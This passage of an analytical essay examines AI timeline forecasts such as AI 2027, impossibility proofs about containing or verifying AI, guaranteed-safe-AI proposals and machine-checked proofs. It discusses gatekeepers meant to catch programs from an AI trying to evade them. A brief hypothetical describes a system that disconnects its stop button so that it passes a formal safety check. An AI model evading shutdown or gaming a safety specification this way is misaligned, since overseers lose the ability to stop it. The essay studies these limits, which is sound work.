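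The weak point of this reasoning is the factor of three. If a funder consults a dozen reviewers, and each has a 5% chance of being enthusiastic about work that will come to nothing, there is a 46% chance that at least one will be enthusiastic. A favourable review is therefore weaker evidence if the funder kept looking until it found an enthusiastic reviewer. In Open Philanthropy's favour, it described the qualifications that made this reviewer unusual, and it said that it would not generally make such a grant on this basis alone. It also increased the grant because it had made more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

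Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, bringing its total general support to about $14.6 million. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), a committee set the size of the 2019 grant by combining its members' judgements. The Army Corps of Engineers lost this kind of discretion, but a private foundation can keep it because no congressman or railway company can demand to see how each member arrived at a figure.

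### A forecast whose curve reached infinity

The advisers' opinion of agent foundations depended partly on when they expected powerful AI, since slow theoretical work is worth less if such AI comes soon. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, supported by appendices and a computer model. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommended the team on the basis of its record, which included first place in a forecasting competition run by RAND.

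A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) concentrates on the part that predicts when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do a top engineer's programming much faster and more cheaply. The model starts from METR's measurements of time horizons. A system has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at a given rate, here 80%, on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecasters started at 15 minutes and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. In one version, to which they gave a probability of roughly 40%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

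4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

However large n becomes, this never exceeds 45 months.

| Growth in time horizon | Doublings | Months at a steady pace | Months if each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold | 10 | 45 | 29.3 |
| About a millionfold | 20 | 90 | 39.5 |
| About a trillionfold | 40 | 180 | 44.3 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 |

In the accelerating version, the starting point hardly matters. When a Reddit user reran the full model with an initial time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

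titotal had other complaints. The forecasters described fitting a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the code ignored the fit and used dates that they had chosen themselves. A graph that they circulated as the model's prediction did not come from the model. titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the data about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

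Anyone could find these faults because the forecasters had published the code. They had offered to pay for corrections, and gave titotal $500. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they admitted several mistakes, including a bug that distorted the estimate of how much AI was speeding up its own development. Fixing the faults found by titotal and another critic, along with some smaller ones, moved one forecaster's median date from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

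They kept the accelerating curve and decided they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such a system is possible, the curve has to reach infinity at some point. This is a fair argument for some kind of acceleration, but it does not support 10% per doubling in particular, and the date depends heavily on that number. At 5%, the limit is 90 months instead of 45.

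The two sides also disagreed about what a model is for. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on shoddy models that they mistook for rigorous research. The forecasters answered that everyone has to make such decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. A student deciding whether to spend three years at law school, for example, is assuming something about when advanced AI will arrive, even if she never names a date. *The practical value of flawed models* also argues that extreme uncertainty is a reason to prepare for the possibility that advanced AI comes soon, which most people have not done. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was grateful for the critique but thought it demanded too close a match with past data in several places.

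Whether the errors matter depends on the decision. Moving the forecast from 2027 to 2029 could change the student's mind. But the advisers who reviewed MIRI in 2016 wanted to know whether transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, and both dates are well within that period. titotal drew six curves to show that many different futures fit the data, and endorsed none of them. Five reach both of the forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder by 2035, and the sixth never does. A funder of slow theoretical work could therefore ignore most of the argument about equations and ask how likely progress is to stall.

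So far the forecast has held up better than the mathematics behind it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same team, estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the speed in the story. It also concedes that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon a fully automated programmer would need. Kokotajlo and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up human programmers. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that AI doubles their speed today, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This forecast depends heavily on the starting point, as it should. If AI speeds programmers up by only 4% today, which Kokotajlo considers about the lowest plausible figure, full automation takes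 44 months.

The team also tried a method based on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date and became somewhat more confident. But Kokotajlo had chosen the numbers for all three. Although the team had tried to choose them without looking at the results, it acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Agreement would be better evidence if a different person had chosen the numbers for each method, without knowing what the others had picked.

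## Proofs that AI cannot be controlled, cannot be built or can be made safe

Forecasters revise their dates when new data arrive, as Kokotajlo's team did, but nobody expects to revise a proof that something is impossible. Some researchers have used such proofs to argue that people cannot control a superintelligent AI, and others to argue that engineers cannot build a human-like one. A third group wants to equip AI systems with proofs of safety. People have based incompatible public claims on these theorems, which are compatible with one another.

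### A program that does harm only if another one stops

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) starts from the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can solve this problem for every program.

To see why, suppose such a procedure existed. We could then write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and uses the procedure to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. The contrary program then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". If we give the contrary program its own text, either prediction will be wrong.

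Alfonseca and colleagues extended this to harmful programs. For any program, one can write another that runs the original in isolation and then harms people. The new program harms people exactly when the original stops. A procedure that could recognise every harmful program could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, states that there is no such number. If the conjecture is true, the program will keep the safe closed forever, but running the program for a million steps cannot establish that it will.

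The theorem is correct. To apply it to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence can run any program on any input, and that it has at least one explicit operation that harms people. They concluded that containing it is "in principle, impossible".

But a theorem about all programs does not show which particular ones cannot be checked. A program that prints the date and stops, for example, is obviously harmless. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) had already pointed out that Turing's theorem allows for an algorithm that gives correct answers about some programs. Even Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that people will not be able to control advanced AI, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs".

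Alfonseca and colleagues knew that engineers verify restricted programs, for example in train scheduling. They thought such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless, because it has to be written in a language that can express any program and respond to the whole state of the world. That may be true of the most ambitious systems. But a program that prints the date can be written in the same language and still be verified, so the language alone does not make a system impossible to verify.

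Assuming that harm is an explicit operation causes a different problem. If harm were that easy to recognise, a guard could block the operation whenever the AI attempted it, without predicting anything. In practice, the same email can be a courtesy or the start of a fraud, and nobody can list every harmful action in advance. This is a serious obstacle to controlling AI, but it is unrelated to whether programs stop.

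The theorem does not show that the systems companies want to build are among those that cannot be checked. It therefore supports neither a ban on superintelligence nor the view that safety testing is a waste of money, though officials who believe that superintelligence "cannot be contained" might draw either conclusion.

### Impossibility papers of 2026

Pérez-Acle's version is more careful. An AI assistant submits programs to a gatekeeper with one rulebook for what to allow and another for what to refuse. A machine must be able to check the evidence for each decision in finite time. The table shows what such evidence can establish for three rules.

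| Rule | Can it confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No | Running the program reveals a violation, but the next step could always be the first one |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No | Reports that match so far may differ later, and a silent program may just be slow |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No | The next request may go unanswered, and no wait is long enough to prove that an answer will never come |

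A time limit makes all three rules checkable, but checking some programs requires running them for almost the whole period. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the checker, not from typical ones. This is reassuring if the gatekeeper only has to catch ordinary bugs, but less so if the AI writing the programs is trying to get past it.

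Even then, the gatekeeper can refuse whatever it cannot clear. Pérez-Acle proved that it needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, rather than a correct verdict on every program. Suppose an office promises to run any program without loops but may reject the rest. A program without loops stops after a limited number of steps, so the gatekeeper can first run it in a sealed copy of the system and see what it does. The assistant would lose its search for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture, and probably much useful software.

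Pérez-Acle stated that the theorems do not show that AI agents in use will fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless. Other papers have bolder titles. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". A complete procedure certifies every safe system. An inspector who rejects every system is infallible and quick but not complete, and a better inspector would certify the systems that are easy to check. People can manage without completeness, as they do when a cautious regulator rejects some safe drugs.

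Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists several results of this type. One is that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Großmann adds that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify, and that some narrow alignment problems may be solvable. An official who read only the title would miss these qualifications. Großmann also argues, without relying on the theorems, that people disagree about which values an AI should follow and that systems which each behave well can still do harm together.

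### Safety relative to a model of the world

Engineers can avoid the problem of checking every program by building one system together with a proof about it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for advanced AI. Its 17 authors included Yoshua Bengio, as well as Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who had made a similar proposal in 2023. David Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder that has backed the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

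They argued that testing cannot provide enough assurance. OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. They compared this with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A deeper theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Their design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can audit.

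Suppose a warehouse robot must never be moving when it is within a metre of a person. It travels at 1 metre per second, notices people 5 metres away and needs one second to stop. In the world model, people walk at no more than 2 metres per second. By the time the robot stops, it has moved at most 1 metre and the person at most 2, so at least 2 metres remain between them, which proves that the robot is safe under this model. If somebody runs towards the robot at 5 metres per second, they will collide even though the proof contains no mistake, because the world model did not include running.

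Dalrymple and colleagues were open about this. They define the guarantee as holding "with respect to the world model", and say the model should cover every relevant effect and overestimate the dangers where it can. The engineers could allow for people moving at 12 metres per second, about as fast as the best sprinters. But the robot would then have to stop whenever anyone came within 14 metres (1 + 12 + 1), so it would hardly move in a busy warehouse. Like Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, it would be safer because it did less useful work.

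For a warehouse, that choice is at least clear, because engineers can measure how fast people run. A system that writes messages to millions of people would need a world model of how they respond to what they read, and nobody has a reliable one. The specification is difficult too. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that harm and causation are hard to define formally, though there are proposals for both.

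A guarantee therefore needs the correction that Ord and colleagues applied to a particle accelerator's safety case. If a verifier proves that the risk of disaster is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, the overall risk is about one in 1,000. Improving the verifier would barely change that figure, but halving the chance of an omission would almost halve it.

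Researchers are trying to measure how good the world model is. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings that a verifier can analyse. It cites work in which the error from simplifying the world can be measured, and proposes that agents detect and correct departures from their specification while they operate. This is the right part of the argument to work on. This work should help most where conditions change slowly, since past measurements of error reveal little about new situations.

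### Learning from people and learning from anything

While Dalrymple and his co-authors were preparing for AI that might surpass people, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presented a proof that engineers could not feasibly create even a human-like system by machine learning. The paper called any AI built in the next few decades a "decoy" that would only appear to resemble a human mind.

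They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with perfect data and any learning method she likes. She can collect as many examples as she wants, each recording a situation and how a person behaved in it. She then looks for a program, no longer than some limit K, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. Its margin over chance must not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. If three out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, chance is 0.3%.

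The proof connects Dr Ingenia's task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle supplies examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and a promise that either some short, fast program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The goal is to tell which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, which most experts believe is impossible. If Dr Ingenia had a fast way to learn, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new questions. If the program did noticeably better than guessing, a perfect program would have to exist, so her task is at least as hard as the puzzle.

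Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, located the mistake in the data. The examples come from human behaviour in the main text, but in the proof they may come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy pointed out that the same proof would show that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs in the well-known ImageNet collection, which they have done since 2012, or even to tell bright images from dark ones.

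Suppose each situation is a string of 100 random zeros and ones, and the right answer is always one particular digit of the string. A learner who knows this can test all 100 positions. After 20 examples, the chance that any wrong position has matched the answer every time is about one in 10,000 (99/2^20). If the answer instead comes from a good cipher with a secret key, no known method would do noticeably better than guessing, however many examples it saw. The theorem covers both cases because a computer can generate either kind of data quickly, and a learner that failed only on ciphers would not contradict it.

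Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy showed that van Rooij and colleagues had failed to prove that a computer cannot learn human behaviour from examples, but he did not prove that it can. He also doubted that anyone could easily repair the proof, because that would require a precise mathematical description of what counts as human-like.

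Language models already seem to meet the low standard set for Dr Ingenia, at least in writing. If we treat a passage as the situation and the next token as the behaviour, a model with a perplexity of 10 is in effect choosing among ten tokens, while a blind guess chooses among about 100,000. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that this covers only part of human behaviour, and that their theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex. But such a theorem cannot show at what size the task becomes unmanageable, so it does not support their forecast for the next few decades.

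In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each solved a problem in computer science that experts had failed to solve for 27 years. This does not show that the systems think as people do. Van Rooij and Guest's more recent *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* criticises the habit of mistaking AI systems for theories of the mind, and that criticism does not depend on a theorem. But a proof about human likeness should not reassure an official deciding whether to prepare for powerful AI, since a system can be very capable, or dangerous, without thinking like a person.

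### When an assumption turns out to be false

The two companies' systems solved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition has a form like "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Trying every choice of values takes 2^n attempts, which is about a million for 20 variables and a trillion for 40. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

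Nobody could prove the hypothesis, but researchers proved many theorems that assume it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gave examples in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. One concerns finding k people in a network of n who all know one another. Checking every group of k takes roughly n^k steps, and if the hypothesis is true, no method can do much better.

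OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows roughly as

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. As n increases, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c above zero. The hypothesis is therefore false. A stronger version, on which researchers had based further results, falls with it.

Fortnow stressed that refuting the hypothesis does not make the results derived from it false. "If the hypothesis is true, finding the group is hard" is still a theorem, but it is no longer a reason to believe that finding the group is hard. Suppose a researcher had been 95% sure of the hypothesis, and thought there was a 50% chance that finding the group would be hard even if the hypothesis was false. She would have been 97.5% confident that finding the group is hard (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5). After the refutation, her confidence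 drops to 50%, although nobody has found a faster way to find the group.

The refutation may also make little practical difference. If C were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would be about 97% of n for a million variables, and would fall to two-thirds of n only with about 10^30 variables. Fortnow added that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

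No such refutation can undermine Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem rests on Turing's result, which does not depend on a conjecture. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is less secure. They called human-like AI "provably infeasible", but an NP-hard problem is infeasible only if there is no fast method for the whole family, which nobody has proved. The refutation does not affect this conjecture, which is weaker and more widely held than the refuted one. Still, an official who hears that something is provably infeasible should ask what the proof assumes, since an assumption that experts had relied on for a generation was refuted in October 2026.

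### Proofs that machines write and check

OpenAI released its refutation with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and every step in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows by its rules. In June, Fortnow had complained on Computational Complexity (2026) that no AI would give him a full Lean proof of something trivial. In October he had not verified OpenAI's proof himself, but he considered it safe to assume the hypothesis was false. By then Anthropic had released its own refutation, and two other researchers had written simpler proofs.

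Lean gives mathematics something like Porter's mechanical objectivity, because it returns the same result whoever runs it. An official who cannot follow a proof no longer has to rely on a small group of experts to check its deductions.

A reader of a machine-checked proof still has to rely on somebody for its meaning. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people must check what the formal statement of a machine-checked theorem means. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker limit on the number of steps than OpenAI's paper does. Both refute the hypothesis, but the paper's figure is not machine-checked.

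A gap of this kind could matter much more in a theorem about AI safety. Suppose a company defines a safe system as one that never continues running after its supervisor presses the stop button. A system that disconnects the button before anyone can press it satisfies this definition, so Lean would accept a proof that it is safe.

Lean would also not have caught the mistake that Guerzhoy found. The theorem about arbitrary data may be correct, and the error is in describing it as a theorem about human behaviour. Guerzhoy found the error by comparing the formal definition with the prose, which a proof checker does not do, though defenders of formalism can reply that the written assumptions let him find it.

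The benefit of machine checking therefore depends on where an argument is likely to fail. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an error in the deductions and, independently, a 10% chance that a bridge premise is false. The chance of at least one fault is 10.9%, and perfect checking of the deductions lowers it only to 10%. For a pure theorem like the refutation, which has no bridge premise, checking can remove nearly all the doubt.

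When proofs take little effort to produce, a theorem is also weaker evidence that its author has thought hard about the subject. The site that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels it "Primarily AI-generated text" and gives the level of human understanding as "some parts". The theorem is therefore poor evidence of how much any person understands about 3-SAT, though that doesn't make it less true.

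Suppose that 60% of careful authors and 5% of careless ones could once support a policy paper with a correct theorem. A reader who thought an author equally likely to be careful or careless would, after seeing a theorem, be 92% confident that the author was careful. If AI raises the shares who can do this to 90% and 60%, her confidence should rise only to 60%. Readers who do not adjust will give careless authors too much credit.

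Advocates could go further and have an AI try hundreds of sets of assumptions until one implies the conclusion they want, then publish only that set, with a flawless proof. But critics can use the same tools. An adviser could ask an AI to change the assumptions one at a time and look for a case in which the conclusion fails. If she limited Dr Ingenia's data to the 100 rules that each pick out one digit, the AI would quickly show that learning is easy. Someone would still have to study people to find out whether they behave more like those rules or like a cipher.
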